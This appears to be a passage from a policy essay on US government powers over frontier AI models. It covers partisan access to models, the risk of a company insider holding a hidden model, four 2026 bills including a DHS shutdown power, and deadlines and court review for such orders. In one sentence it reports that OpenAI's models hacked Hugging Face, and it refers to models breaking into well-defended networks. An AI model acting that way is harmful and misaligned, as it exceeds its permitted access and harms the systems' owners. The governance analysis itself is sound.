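The president has no general power to requisition a model, so under current law the claim that a seized capability ends up with him is the weakest of the five. But he may not need to seize a model if he can decide who gets access to it.

In a hypothetical from Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, the administration decides that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, and so gives only the Republicans the latest models before an election. Because the rules are secret, the Democrats might never find out. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

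Existing law would not reliably prevent officials from favoring the Republicans over the Democrats in access to a model. Corporations may not contribute to national party committees, so a developer could not give the Republicans free use of a model, but if they paid the normal price, election law would impose few limits. The Hatch Act forbids federal employees to use their official authority to influence an election, but it exempts the president and vice president. If the Democrats learned of the decision in time, they could argue that officials were violating the First Amendment by discriminating against them for their political views.

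A president who obtained the hidden model itself would have more tempting uses for it, such as hacking a political opponent's email. The model can break into well-defended networks, and an email account is easier to reach than a power grid. Such hacking would be a crime, but the people who would have to investigate it work for the president.

### Why the insider may be worse

Defenders of strong powers can reply that this argument should compare the president with the insider, not with an ideal government. Nobody elected the company's chief executive in version A, he doesn't have to notify Congress, and no court reviews what he does with the model. A president must leave office after two terms at most, and his orders pass through officials and lawyers who may object, resign or leak them. Anthropic was able to take Hegseth to court and won half of its case, but a company that loses a negotiation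 to a rival with a secret model doesn't know it has anything to complain about.

They can add that delay can do harm. At 10 gigabits per second, the firm in version C could send the fund a two-terabyte copy of the weights in about 27 minutes. If the engineers in version B sold the software flaws they have been collecting, the buyers could attack hospitals before a judge had read the first brief. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

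The risk of abuse depends on whether the government takes a model or only requires disclosure. Critics argue, with good reason, that a president already has an army, prosecutors and intelligence agencies, so adding the strongest AI model to them is more dangerous than leaving it with a company that has none of these. The government can also arrest an insider, whereas nobody can easily stop a president who controls the police. This argument applies when the government takes the model, because that replaces one secret holder with a more powerful one. If officials only require a chief executive to tell them about his model, he still has it, but both he and the government know what it can do, which makes abuse by either a little harder.

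The insider threat is therefore a strong reason to compel disclosure and allow brief emergency restrictions, but a weak reason to let a president take models and keep them.

### Four bills in Congress

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to give the government clearer powers. One bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

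The news site Transformer compared three other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. They differ in what would prompt officials to act, so they would also differ in how they treat a model that nobody plans to release.

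| Proposal | What would prompt action | Who would decide | Likely effect on a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system's capacity for catastrophic harm | Homeland Security | Could shut it down, once officials knew of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Signs that a model is dangerous | New Commerce regulator | Little, unless evaluations covered models used only in-house |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Little, because its holder plans no release |
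| SAFE AI Act (draft) | What evaluators inside the company find | New Commerce regulator | Best chance of discovery in version A |

The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to reveal the model in version A. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice staff writing code with something better than the company's best product. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and an evaluator in the employer's offices could not see the rented servers in version B. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to test a model before using it widely.

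The MONITOR Act's approval rule, like the June letter, could give companies a reason to keep their best models in-house. The Kill Switch Act avoids that problem because its coverage depends on what a system can do, but it works only after someone has discovered the system.

### Deadlines, Congress and the courts

Each remedy can be abused in a different way, so each needs its own limit. A shutdown order should expire quickly unless officials renew it with reasons, because the developer loses customers every day it lasts. Under an approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act, officials need a deadline, or they can block a disfavored company's model by never answering. Evaluators who work inside a company for years pose less risk of sudden harm, but they will learn trade secrets that a president's allies would want. The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's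 models improve, which could quietly favor a competitor, so officials should have to publish any such limit and apply it to every developer.

All four proposals give the decision to a department. Companies can normally challenge a department's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which they cannot use against the president himself. Congress can exempt decisions from that law, however, as it did for most export controls. Review may also be weak under the FRONTIER Act, because it sets no binding federal safety standards for a judge to measure a decision against.

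Notice to Congress achieves little if officials can choose what to include. Hegseth wrote to the congressional committees about Anthropic, as § 3252 required, but did not say in his letters what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. A useful notice would have to include the evidence, the alternatives officials rejected and the date the order ends.

### Narrower powers or stronger ones

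Maldonado wants the government to have a clearer but more tightly limited power to switch off a model. A company would get written notice, time to fix the problem, a timetable and a right to appeal, and officials would try smaller remedies first. They would also have to show that foreign models, or models anyone can download, don't already have the same dangerous ability. That test might have prevented the June shutdown, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws.

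These limits suit a public model with a known flaw much better than a hidden model. In version C, written notice would give the firm time to send the weights abroad. In such emergencies, federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless they extend it. A similar rule for AI would let officials freeze a transfer at once but require them to justify the freeze to a judge within two weeks. Under the 2018 procurement law, which lacks a firm deadline, Hegseth claimed urgency to skip the advance notice, and Anthropic was still in court months later.

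The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models that would, in some respects, be stronger than any power a president clearly has now. In return, officials would have to disclose what they had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. Conner would apply those safeguards "regardless of the authority used", so a president could not avoid them by sending an export letter. This would do more to curb misuse than adding safeguards only to the new law.

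The congressional override is the weakest part of the plan because the president could veto it, just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency. It would be safer to have every restriction lapse after a month or two unless Congress votes to continue it. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model offline, and his opponents would not need a two-thirds majority to bring it back.
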